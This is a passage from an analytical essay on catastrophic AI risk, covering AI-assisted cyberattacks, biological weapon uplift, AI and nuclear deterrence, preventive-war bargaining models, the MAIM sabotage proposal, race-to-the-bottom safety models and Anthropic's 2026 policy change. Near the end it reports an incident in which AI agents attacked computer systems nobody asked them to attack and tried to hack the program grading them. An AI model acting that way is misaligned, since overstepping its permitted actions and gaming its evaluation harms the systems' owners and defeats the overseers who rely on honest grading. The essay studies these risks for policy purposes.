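Neither the NCSC nor the FBI put a number on the overall rise, and warning people about attacks is part of their job. Other reports also suggest a rise, though less firmly. Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*, reports that some security companies were turning away clients because they could not keep up with the attacks, although others in the industry disagreed. The case for a real increase is strong, but nobody has measured its size well.

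These attacks fit very well with the 2018 prediction that existing threats would grow. Those threats have grown for the reasons Brundage and colleagues gave, as AI does work that once took skilled labour. The forecast of new kinds of attack has less support, since the NCSC found familiar weaknesses and tools that gave the typical attacker no new abilities. The attacks were also not especially well targeted, because the software tries everything it can, which makes it very noisy.

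The strongest AI models can do more than these tools. On 1 December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Two AI models had just solved the hardest hacking test built by the AI Security Institute, a British government body that evaluates advanced AI, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The institute had not planted a flaw for the models to find. If criminals get models this capable, the reassuring parts of the November assessment may not hold for long.

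Brundage and colleagues examined whether attackers or defenders would benefit more in the long run, but did not settle the question. Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, expects attackers to gain more at first. In September, Martin reported Chismon's argument that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. A criminal loses little when an unreliable agent fails, but an organisation that lets one reconfigure its network might shut down a hospital or a payment system, so it has to wait for better technology.

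### Why the attacks have not led to catastrophe

The cyberattacks of 2026 support the 2018 report's argument better than Karnofsky's. They involve stolen data and broken security, which are serious harms but ones organisations can usually recover from, and the attackers did not need AI to invent a powerful new technology first. Karnofsky's argument concerned transformative AI, which he never predicted would arrive by 2026, so ten years without a catastrophe doesn't refute it. The attacks do show that AI can become very useful to criminals well before misuse threatens the whole world.

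Attackers' motives are part of the explanation. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want, though it will very probably make them faster and more efficient. Most criminals want money and would not benefit from a ruined economy, so easier attacks lead mainly to more theft. A catastrophe would require either an attacker who wants mass destruction, which is much rarer, or an attack that does far more damage than intended. We can learn little about the chance of either from the number of attempts in 2026.

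Cyberattacks could do the most harm by hitting infrastructure. In *Cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC says it expects AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years, and it blames years of underspending on technology for leaving organisations exposed. A long nationwide power cut could kill many people, but it would be unlikely to become a global catastrophe by Open Philanthropy's standard unless many countries lost essential services together and could not restore them, or a government mistook the attack for the start of a war.

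### Would AI help someone make a biological weapon?

A disease can spread around the world from a single release, so one small group could in principle cause a global catastrophe, which no hacker has done. In an essay on its approach to AI safety, now on Coefficient Giving's site, Open Philanthropy warns that AI could help people engineer pathogens far more lethal and transmissible than any found in nature. This risk is much closer to Karnofsky's original argument than hacking is, because AI would be speeding up work on a separate and very powerful technology.

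The evidence on whether AI gives such help was mixed when Coefficient Giving wrote about it. One group of researchers had found that language models could help people with little or no laboratory training develop new pathogens. The think tank RAND had found that the models of the time did not substantially increase the risk of a biological attack. In RAND's study, teams playing attackers drew up plans, some with a chatbot and some with only the internet, and experts saw no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. Open Philanthropy had funded both groups and noted that they had tested somewhat different conditions, so both results could be right.

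A study of planning may overstate the danger, because someone with a good plan still has to do difficult laboratory work, much of which people learn by practice. It may also understate the danger from later systems, because a finding that models gave little help applies only to the models tested. In February 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models were approaching the level at which they might help people design biological weapons, and AI systems had also improved rapidly at virology. Neither company reported that anyone had used a model to make such a weapon.

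Open Philanthropy also pointed out that AI companies can't fully predict a model's abilities before building it. Without good tests, a company might not learn that its model could help design a pathogen until thousands or even millions of people were using the model. Defenders could watch hacking attacks increase and warn organisations to fix their systems, but the first successful attack with an engineered pandemic might be the catastrophe itself, so the fact that none has happened so far is much less reassuring.

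## How could AI upset the balance of power between states?

AI could set off a war between major powers even without terrorist misuse or a malfunction. In 2015, Open Philanthropy gave the example of AI-run military strategy, which might unsettle a nuclear rival in advance. Its staff expected such a system to have different consequences from autonomous weapons, which pick their own targets on the battlefield. In 2017, Dewey warned of "preemptive conflict" as AI shifted influence between countries.

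Neither text explains why a country would go to war over a technology its rival had not finished building. Research on nuclear weapons and on the causes of war suggests two reasons. AI might help a country find and destroy the weapons its enemy would use to retaliate. A country might also prefer to fight now, while it still has a good chance of winning, because it expects AI to make its rival much stronger.

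### Finding the weapons meant for retaliation

Nuclear deterrence depends on the threat of retaliation. If a country could destroy all its enemy's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack, it would have much less to fear. Nuclear powers therefore try to keep some weapons that would survive such an attack, which strategists call second-strike forces. As missiles became more accurate, fixed silos became easier to destroy, and the major powers came to rely on submarines and on launchers that move by road or rail.

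These forces survive mainly because they are hard to find. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, Geist and Lohn (2018) asked whether AI could make them easier to find by 2040, drawing on three workshops that RAND held in 2017 with nuclear experts and AI researchers. AI could help analyse surveillance data, recognise launchers automatically and steer the drones that carry the sensors. Military planners had wanted these capabilities for decades, and in the late 1980s an American research project tried to use AI to target Soviet mobile missiles.

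Even after an attacker finds a mobile launcher, it can drive away while a weapon is in flight. In RAND's calculations, an attacker would need three of the large American W88 warheads, with a flight time of ten minutes, to be confident of destroying one launcher, or five of the smaller W76. One or two nuclear cruise missiles might be enough from close by, and at a range of a few minutes' flight even conventional weapons might work. A threat to use conventional weapons is easier to believe than a nuclear one, so it would put the other side under more pressure in a crisis.

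An attacker would therefore need forces near the launchers as well as good tracking software. Geist and Lohn suggest that states could agree not to base such weapons within a certain distance, and could verify compliance. This is promising because missiles and aircraft are much easier to inspect than software.

A tracking system could be dangerous even if it didn't work, as long as the other side believed it might. Geist and Lohn think a system that almost works could be worse than one that does. A country that fears for its second-strike forces may build more weapons or plan to launch them at the first sign of an attack. They saw hints of this in Russia, which had revealed plans for a nuclear-armed underwater drone that could steer itself around American defences. Russia was also reinvesting in large silo-based missiles, which it would probably have to fire during an attack because they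 might not survive one. Planning to launch so quickly makes false alarms more dangerous, such as the one in 1983, when the Soviet warning system malfunctioned and reported American missiles that did not exist.

A country can feel threatened by technology meant for use against another. The United States would like to be able to track the launchers of a minor nuclear power, but Russia and China worry that the United States could later use the same technology against them.

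At one of the RAND workshops, a group of mostly nuclear experts concluded that AI could make second-strike forces vulnerable. A group that included a prominent AI researcher disagreed, because small, deliberate changes to a machine learning system's inputs can fool it, and states could use such tricks to hide their launchers. But a country can't test its tricks on its enemy's secret system, so it may stay anxious even if they would work. Whether hiding or finding will have the advantage is still unsettled, and a RAND report by Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) treats hiding versus finding as one of four basic military competitions that AI could reshape.

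### AI as a military adviser

In 2015, Open Philanthropy imagined a system that would run a country's strategy, not just search for missiles. Geist and Lohn considered a more modest version, an AI adviser that helps leaders decide whether to escalate a conflict. They thought it reasonable to expect something like this by 2040. If such systems beat people at military wargames, commanders might come to trust their advice at least as much as that of human advisers.

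That trust might be a mistake. There has never been a nuclear exchange, so developers have no real examples to train a system on, though people have none to learn from either. An enemy would also have a strong incentive to hack the system, corrupt its training data or feed it misleading information. If the enemy came to believe, even wrongly, that it had found a pattern of launches the software would classify as harmless, it might attack, and deterrence would have failed.

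A reliable AI adviser could make war less likely. Better warning systems would cause fewer false alarms, and leaders who were confident of detecting an attack would have less reason to keep their forces ready to launch immediately. Some workshop participants discussed sharing an AI adviser with the enemy, so that each side could see what would provoke the other. But an enemy who knew exactly what would provoke a response could do anything short of that. Participants agreed that the greatest danger would come just after a new system entered service, when people had not yet learned its faults.

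Leaders have so far been reluctant to give up the decision to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union reportedly considered a system that would retaliate automatically if it lost contact with the political leadership, but chose one that kept a human in charge. Open Philanthropy was still mentioning the danger of automation in 2020, when Muehlhauser wrote in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* that even narrow AI could do harm on the scale of the Industrial Revolution if the United States and Russia automated key parts of nuclear command and this led to an unintended war. He hoped such a war was very unlikely.

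### Why a declining state might fight first

War destroys things that both sides want, so two governments that agree on who would probably win should be able to find a settlement they both prefer to fighting. In a widely cited 1995 article, *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon asked why they sometimes fail. One reason is that governments hide their strength and bluff. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders thought they were almost certain to beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at about even.

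States may also fail to avoid war because they can't make binding promises, which Fearon calls a commitment problem. A rising state can promise not to exploit its future strength, but there is no world government to enforce that promise. Its rival may therefore start a preventive war. The rival may do so even if it doesn't expect an attack, because it fears the terms it will have to accept in peacetime once it is weaker.

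Dewey's phrase "preemptive conflict" usually refers to a war that a country starts because whoever strikes first has a better chance of winning. Vulnerable second-strike forces could cause such a war, but the shift of influence that Dewey described fits preventive war better. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows that the two kinds of war follow much the same logic, because a country that decides not to strike first gives its enemy the chance to do so, and so suddenly loses power.

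An example based on Powell's reasoning shows how large the loss has to be. Two states are dividing a prize worth 1 a year, such as the revenue from a disputed region. Each values next year's revenue at 0.9 times this year's, so the prize is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 in total. A war would cost each side 0.5, and the winner would keep the whole prize for good.

One state has a 60 percent chance of winning today, so fighting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.5 = 5.5 to it. If it waits a year, its chance will change to p and stay there. Its rival could then get 10(1 − p) − 0.5 by fighting and would never settle for less, which would leave the first state at most 10p + 0.5. Even if the rival gave up the entire prize this year to avoid war, waiting would be worth no more than 1 + 0.9(10p + 0.5). This is less than 5.5 when p is below 45 percent, so a state that expects its chance to fall that far would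 rather fight now.

Both states would do better with a permanent 60–40 split, which would give the declining state 6 instead of 5.5 and the rival 4 instead of the 3.5 it could expect from war. The declining state turns it down because the rival would demand more after a year and could back the demand with force.

The threshold depends a great deal on what war costs:

| Cost of war to each side | The declining state fights now if its later chance of winning will be below |
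|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45 percent |
| 1 | 34 percent |
| 2 | 13 percent |
| 3 | It never fights |

The threshold also depends on who sets the terms later. The 45 percent figure generously assumes that the rival will accept the bare minimum. In Fearon's version, the rising state dictates the terms and leaves the other side only what it could get by fighting, 10p − 0.5. With the same numbers, the threshold rises to 55 percent, so a drop of slightly more than five percentage points is enough to cause a war.

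The example also assumes that both governments know the odds, care only about average outcomes and act as single decision-makers, with no third country involved. Its least realistic assumption for AI may be that war settles the matter permanently. A country can rebuild a bombed data centre, so an attack that falls short of conquest may only delay it, which would make the attack worth less than the example suggests.

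### What slow change, secrecy and verification would alter

Powell found that large, rapid shifts in power cause wars of this kind. In the example, a fall from 60 to 30 percent in one year leads to war. If the same fall took ten years, at three points a year, there would be no war, because the rival could make up for each small loss with concessions. The speed of AI progress is therefore very important to the argument. Economic growth usually changes the balance between large countries over decades, which leaves time to bargain.

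Secrecy can cause a war over a system that doesn't exist. Suppose the declining state thinks its chances are equally likely to stay at 60 percent or fall to 20 percent, depending on what its rival is building in secret. On average it expects 40 percent, which is below the threshold, so it attacks. The rival may have been building nothing, in which case inspectors who could show this would have prevented the war. But if inspectors had found a powerful AI system, they would have confirmed the state's fear and made war more likely. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay that applies Fearon's ideas to AI, raises the same concern about transparency. It also notes that outsiders can estimate the size of a data centre from satellite images but can't see which algorithms it runs.

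Verification helps more when it comes with a limit on what the rising state may build. Fearon notes that a rising state can have good reason to give up some of its new strength, since this may save it from attack. European powers sometimes did something similar by letting rivals make matching gains. An AI leader might accept a cap on its computing power or share its systems if its rival could verify this.

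The theory has some historical support. In 1914 German leaders feared that the Russian army would soon be too strong, and Russia could not credibly promise restraint in the Balkans. But Fearon doubts that this fear produced the war on its own, because German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. The fear made them more willing to take a serious risk. Fear of a rival's AI might similarly make governments more reckless in a crisis over something else.

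### A decisive lead, and sabotage to prevent it

Preventive war makes little sense between countries with secure nuclear forces. In the example, once each side's losses from war exceed about 2.6, roughly a quarter of the prize's total value, no decline in power is large enough to justify fighting, and the losses from a nuclear war would surely be greater than that. The case for an AI war between nuclear powers therefore depends on the prospect that AI would give one of them what Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else.

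Such a lead would change the calculation. Suppose the rival could win without losses once its AI was ready. The declining state would then get at most 1 by waiting, this year's prize, and nothing afterwards. Fighting today would bring it 6 minus its losses in the war, so it would fight unless those losses exceeded 5. The two dangers are connected because AI that made second-strike forces useless would remove the threat of losses that normally keeps a rising nuclear power in check.

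*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* puts the chance that a country would gain a decisive advantage if it alone developed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, above 50 percent. No treaty could restrain such a country, since by definition nobody could punish it for breaking one. The essay suggests two ways to make the country's promises believable. Better lie detection might show that leaders meant what they signed, but this would not solve Fearon's problem, which arises even when states understand each other's motives perfectly. Sincere leaders can also change their minds or lose office. A superintelligence that refused to help its government subdue other countries would be a better safeguard, if outsiders could confirm that it would refuse and that nobody could retrain it.

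Even a cost of 5 is probably less than that of a full nuclear war, so a country that feared falling behind would look for a less destructive option. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposed that such a country could threaten to sabotage its rival's AI projects. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the AI data company Scale AI. They called the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Neither the United States nor China would try to build superintelligence alone, because each would expect the other to wreck the attempt. The attacks could begin with covert sabotage and escalate to open cyberattacks, then strikes on data centres and finally wider hostilities.

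MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, an essay that represents only its author's views, compares this plan with the usual conditions for successful deterrence. One condition is a clear limit that the other side can monitor. Hendrycks suggested setting the limit at thousands of AI systems doing AI research without people. He expected this to take months, long enough for a rival to notice and disrupt it. *Refining MAIM* argues that it might go faster, and that companies are likely to approach the limit gradually as AI does more of their research, so that no single step seems to justify an attack. The plan also relies on threats to get rivals to accept inspections, but a government would need those inspections to know when to carry out its threats.

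The essay also argues that sabotage is unlikely to stop a large project, because developers can restore a damaged model from an earlier copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In tabletop exercises, players for the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed development but did not stop it. If the threat of delay is too weak, governments may have to threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI, which carries a greater risk of uncontrolled escalation. The essay recommends setting the limit much earlier, at making advanced chips or building very large data centres, because these activities are easier to monitor.

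Delaying a rival is more useful than the essay suggests, though. If slow shifts in power rarely cause wars, then sabotage that spread a rival's gains over ten years instead of one might help keep the peace, even if the rival eventually finished its project. This would only work if the sabotage did not itself provoke a war.

Other replies raised similar doubts. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argued that a rival's progress is harder to observe than the proposal assumes, and Wildeford argued in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that sabotage would probably fail. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more sympathetic, because deterrence would slow both sides down instead of speeding them up as a race would. But if companies made their projects very hard to hack or sabotage, the only deterrent left would be the threat of a missile attack,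 which would be dangerously unstable. Companies have good reasons to improve their security anyway, since criminals and spies want to steal their models.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replied that the description fits an attempt to dominate the world through superintelligence much better, and that threatening to stop such an attempt is a form of self-defence. This is a fair point about blame, but the government whose data centres were sabotaged would decide whether to retaliate, and it is unlikely to accept that it was the aggressor.

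### Would anyone gain a decisive lead?

Sceptics doubt that AI could overcome nuclear deterrence. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to destroy almost every weapon at about the same time. If it had an independent 95 percent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, about five would survive on average, and the chance of destroying them all would be roughly 0.6 percent. At 99 percent per launcher, the attacker would still miss at least one nearly two-thirds of the time, and it would also have to find submarines. Some of Geist and Lohn's participants also thought that even advanced AI would lack the data to tell real launchers from decoys.

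This reasoning holds well for missiles but less well for a cyberattack, which might disable many weapons through one shared flaw. MIRI's essay mentions that a rapid advance in AI might produce such a cyberweapon.

A decisive lead might also not last, because rivals can copy published methods, hire away researchers or steal the models themselves. Geist and Lohn observed that armed forces take much longer to buy new equipment than AI takes to improve. A country a few months ahead in software might lose its lead before it built the sensors and missiles to exploit it. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) describes AI competition as a marathon as well as a sprint, in which countries also have to limit the damage from accidents and misuse. According to RAND's summary of the paper, a country that lost the sprint to advanced AI could still pull ahead later if it managed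 those risks somewhat better.

A temporary lead can still be dangerous. In the worked example, if the declining state's chance of winning fell to 30 percent for one year and then recovered, it would still prefer to fight now, because its rival could use that year to win the prize for good. The sceptics therefore need to show that a lead would be too small or too short to use, not merely that it would end. Automated AI research makes this harder to show, because it might quickly widen a lead of a few months. But military procurement is slow, which is good evidence that the first few months of a lead would be hard to turn into victory on the battlefield.

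Even if the sceptics are right, governments may not believe them. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) trace the danger of an all-out race to the expectation that the first country to build human-level AI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. The subject is less neglected than it was when Amodei raised it. RAND and Perry World House, a University of Pennsylvania institute, commissioned papers from experts for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), and expected the race between the United States and China to intensify.

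Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, much as the superpowers made their nuclear forces harder to destroy in the Cold War. An enemy has less reason to attack something that will survive. Resilience conflicts with deterrence by sabotage, however, which works only if AI projects remain easy to damage. A country that could no longer slow its rival by sabotage might also feel more desperate about falling behind.

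For this reason, resilience probably has to come with some limit on what each side builds. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and assurances between rivals instead of threatening preventive war. His proposal also faces Fearon's problem, because each government would have to believe that the other would still hold back once it was ahead. A limit on chips or large data centres would be easier to trust than a promise about intentions, since inspectors can count chips and buildings.

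## Why would racing make accidents more likely?

A government may rush its AI projects for fear of falling behind, even if it would never attack a rival's data centre, and a company may rush for profit. Karnofsky warned that such haste could lead to accidents, and Dewey attributed this risk to the trade-off between safety and speed.

Neither of them estimated how much safety a developer would give up. A disaster would hurt the developer that caused it, so even a fierce competitor has a reason to stop giving up safety at some point. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a simple mathematical model to find that point. The paper was a Future of Humanity Institute technical report, and a journal version followed in 2016.

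### How much safety would competing teams give up?

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and only the winner's AI matters. Armstrong and colleagues define the race as follows:

- There are n teams. Each has a capability, c, which stands for its skill at building AI. Chance sets c anywhere from 0 to m, with every value equally likely.
- Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so giving up 0.1 of safety helps as much as having 0.1 more capability.
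- The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins. If e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The number m measures how much skill matters compared with skimping on safety. When m is large, teams usually differ so much in skill that skimping on safety rarely changes which team wins.

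Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation in 2013, when organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Since no team knows anything the others don't, all n teams choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/n chance of winning.

Now imagine that one team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount, d:

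- It becomes more likely to win. It overtakes its strongest rival if that rival was ahead by less than d, which has a probability of about d/m. Winning in the rival's place is worth s − s(1 − e) = se, because either team's AI works with probability s. The expected gain is therefore d × se/m.
- Its AI becomes more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway. Those have a probability of 1/n, so the expected loss is d/n.

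The team has no reason to change its safety level when the gain equals the loss, se/m = 1/n, which gives s = m/(ne). Safety can't exceed 1, so each team chooses the smaller of 1 and m/(ne). This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. Teams don't cut safety further because a better chance of winning wouldn't make up for the greater risk that the winning AI causes a disaster.

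With m = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 1/2, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Four teams choose 1/4, and the chance rises to 75 percent. If the enmity between two teams halves to e = 0.5, then m/(ne) = 1 and they take every precaution.

If the two bitter rivals both took full precautions (a safety level of 1), each could expect a payoff of 0.5. In equilibrium, each expects only 0.25, because it has a half chance of winning with an AI that has a half chance of working. Full precautions don't last because if one rival kept its safety level at 1, the other would do best by dropping to about 0.82. That would raise its chance of winning to two-thirds and its expected payoff to about 0.54, and leave its more careful rival with 0.33. The situation resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by betraying the other but both end up worse off than if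 neither had.

### Why knowing more can make the race more dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that the danger grows when teams know how capable they are. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks if it is weak, to make up for lower skill. A team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/(ne − e + 1), or 1 if that is smaller. For two teams with m = e = 1, this is x/2. The stronger team wins, and its capability averages 2/3, so the average safety of the winning AI is 1/3.

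When everyone's capability is public, safety depends on the size of the leader's advantage. To overtake a leader ahead by 0.2, the runner-up would have to accept a safety level 0.2 below the leader's. The leader can discourage this by lowering its own safety until overtaking isn't worth the risk, which happens at a safety level of 0.2/e, where e is the enmity between teams. With full enmity, a leader that is barely ahead takes almost no precautions.

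The formulas give these chances of disaster when m = 1:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 4 teams, e = 1 | 75% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 4 teams, e = 0.5 | 50% | 68% | 61% |

Halving the enmity between two teams therefore removes the danger only if they don't know how capable they are. Adding teams can even help in one case, when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own skill level. With more teams, the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took big risks.

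Nobody can measure m or e for real companies, so these percentages aren't forecasts. The finding about information is also hard to reconcile with the idea that openness between rivals can prevent a war. Several works count secrecy among the harms of racing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), for example, argues that secrecy hampers public debate about the dangers. Armstrong and colleagues concede that secrecy can hinder trust.

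The effect of sharing information depends largely on what the rivals learn. In the model, teams learn about each other's skill but cannot make a binding deal about precautions. Inspecting those precautions would make such a deal easier to keep. The model therefore gives a reason to be careful about revealing who is ahead, but it is a poor argument against safety inspections.

### When carelessness doesn't pay

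Armstrong and colleagues assume that cutting corners on safety always makes a team faster and that nothing goes wrong until someone has won. *To regulate or not* (2019) drops the second assumption. In its model, careful developers spend resources on safety and move more slowly, while careless ones may suffer a disaster during the race and lose what they have gained.

A simple example shows how racing can change a developer's incentives. Suppose two equally matched developers each have a 50 percent chance of winning if both are careful. If only one skips precautions, it wins unless it suffers a ruinous failure in any of five stages. With a 10 percent chance of failure at each stage, it gets through all five 59 percent of the time, so skipping precautions improves its odds of winning. With a 20 percent chance, it gets through only 33 percent of the time and would do better to be careful.

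An essay in TIME, *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, compares the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully, but someone sprints, fearing that a more reckless person will sprint first. Even so, each person's best choice might be to go slowly. The earlier model allows for this too, because teams take full precautions whenever m is at least ne.

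These arguments are strongest for failures that show up early. A company whose system leaks customer data or embarrasses it in public has a commercial reason to be more careful next time. Karnofsky was worried about systems that would behave well in testing and fail later, when they were already powerful. Any commercial penalty for that kind of carelessness would come too late to prevent the harm.

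Companies may also gain from being careful. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic shows that responsible practices are possible and market forces push other companies to copy them. When someone joins Anthropic because of such a practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he writes that a few such messages almost always make those companies much more interested in the practice. He admits that the strategy works better for a company in the lead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race to superintelligence as well as to improve their safety practices, and considers even the best of those practices inadequate.

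*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants in a race chose between safe and unsafe development. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was the opponent's previous move. Participants who were ahead were less likely to take the unsafe option, while those who had fallen behind had more to gain from a gamble. Participants' general appetite for risk didn't significantly predict their choices once the researchers accounted for these circumstances.

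This fits the prediction that weak teams take more risks, and suggests that appointing cautious people to run AI companies may not help much if the companies remain in a close race. The analyses were exploratory, though, and players in an experiment don't answer to investors, regulators or a safety team.

### Can talk of a race start one?

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, warned that a race to develop AI could be dangerous, and so could merely describing AI development as a race. Both could encourage developers to neglect safety and governance, or raise the risk of conflict. An article in *Foreign Affairs* (2019) argued that the real danger for each country was that everyone would believe there was a race and rush to deploy unsafe systems, rather than that the country would fall behind in AI.

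Enmity in the Armstrong model helps explain how talk could have this effect. A team's enmity depends on how bad it thinks a rival's victory would be, and people can change that belief without changing the technology. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI" is that China wins global dominance, as quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Taken literally, this ranks a Chinese victory as worse than an AI disaster, which would mean an enmity greater than 1. Armstrong and colleagues left such cases out of their model. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that officials who think this way might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI.

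Talk of an AI race has reached the American government. According to Transformer, Silicon Valley's biggest companies have promoted the idea of a race with China in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. The Trump administration called its AI action plan "Winning the AI Race", and Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* objected that the administration treated AI as a contest with one finish line and one winner. An article in Lawfare argued that the economic case for racing is weak because AI products have few of the network effects that would keep the first company dominant. The Bennett School, a public policy school at Cambridge, published a collection of essays in 2026 against treating AI as a zero-sum competition.

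It's hard to tell how much of the competition comes from talk of a race. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged that this talk also reflected real changes, such as companies competing for a small pool of researchers and China announcing its ambition to lead the world in AI. Companies would probably compete for customers and staff even if politicians never mentioned a race. The talk is likely to matter more for governments, which have to guess at each other's intentions and may take a slogan as a statement of policy.

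*Against racing to AGI* makes a related objection to treating the contest between countries as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whatever the other side does. If one country's decision to race makes its rival more likely to race, the first country can't count on a lead while the rival holds back. It has to compare a race between both countries with a world in which both might go more slowly, and racing then looks much less attractive. The experiment partly supports this, since players tended to respond to an unsafe move with one of their own.

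### Do the competitors want to slow down?

In a July 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky, who had by then joined Anthropic, also rejected the prisoner's dilemma as a description of AI, but for a different reason. He said it assumes that everyone wants to go slowly and hurries only to keep up. He thought too many of the people building AI had no wish to slow down, because some don't believe in the risks and others may accept them. If Anthropic withdrew, he thought, its competitors would be delighted and would find it easier to hire. Even if everyone who shared his concerns stopped working on AI capabilities, he expected progress to slow only slightly.

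Karnofsky has an interest in this conclusion, because it helps justify working at a leading AI company. He also has a large financial stake in Anthropic, because his wife is a co-founder and its president. The argument still deserves an answer, and it exposes a weakness in the Armstrong model, which assumes that every team knows exactly how dangerous it is to cut corners. A team that believed its AI would be safe without precautions would drop them all to improve its chance of winning, even if its rivals were very careful.

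Suppose that two teams in the model don't know their capabilities, with m = e = 1, and that one takes no precautions. The more careful team's best safety level falls from 1/2 to 1/3. It then wins only 22 percent of the time, and the overall chance of disaster is about 93 percent. If the careful team withdrew, disaster would be certain. This supports Karnofsky's reason for staying in the race, but it also shows that the race would make even his own company less safe.

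Karnofsky's argument therefore affects how to reduce the danger more than how large the danger is. If careful companies agreed to slow down together, a competitor that saw no risk could still race ahead unless it changed its mind or had to obey rules. In the same interview, Karnofsky thought companies could get large safety benefits at little cost, in ways that others might copy. But he told 80,000 Hours that the only way to be highly confident of safety was to escape the race and make everyone follow the same rules, and he rated humanity's handling of AI as close to 0 out of 10.

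### Anthropic drops a promise to pause

A 2026 change to Anthropic's safety policy is a good test of these ideas. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set out the precautions the company would need at each level of AI capability. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put them in place in time. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, eleven other companies later adopted similar policies, which is some evidence for a race to the top.

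On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. It argued mainly that the danger depends on what every leading developer does, so if it slowed down alone, less responsible companies might take the lead. Futurism reported that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The change affected what Anthropic would do next and didn't remove any precautions it already had. The old policy started from strong precautions and allowed the company to weaken them if competitors didn't have similar ones. Under the new policy, Anthropic starts from a lower level and will go further if others do or if it has a clear lead. For example, it now recommends that the whole industry have security good enough to stop a foreign state from stealing models, but it doesn't promise to achieve this alone.

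This is close to what Karnofsky feared in 2016, and by now he was helping to write the policy. In a post about *responsible scaling policy v3*, he said he had pushed for the change for about a year, mainly to fix design flaws. The old policy gave staff an incentive to play down how capable a model was, since admitting it could trigger a pause. He saw no way to protect against state-backed hackers within about two years without something like a pause, possibly for years, and he thought Anthropic would be making a mistake if it paused unless others did too.

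Williams and Freund were unhappy about the change at first but came to see it more positively. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and preferred an honest policy to a promise it wouldn't keep. They also valued its new commitment to publish regular reports on the risks of its models, including some used only inside the company. They worried that other companies would weaken their own promises without offering anything in return.

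The episode shows competition weakening a commitment, but it doesn't show that this led to an accident. Later that year, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) cited an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The agents also tried to hack the program grading them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. This was an accident in Karnofsky's 2016 sense, but one incident can't show whether a slower industry would have avoided it.

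### A six-week delay

Amodei argued in September 2026 that companies needed to slow down. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers of more capable models from the weak ones they had then. By 2026 there was plenty to study, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

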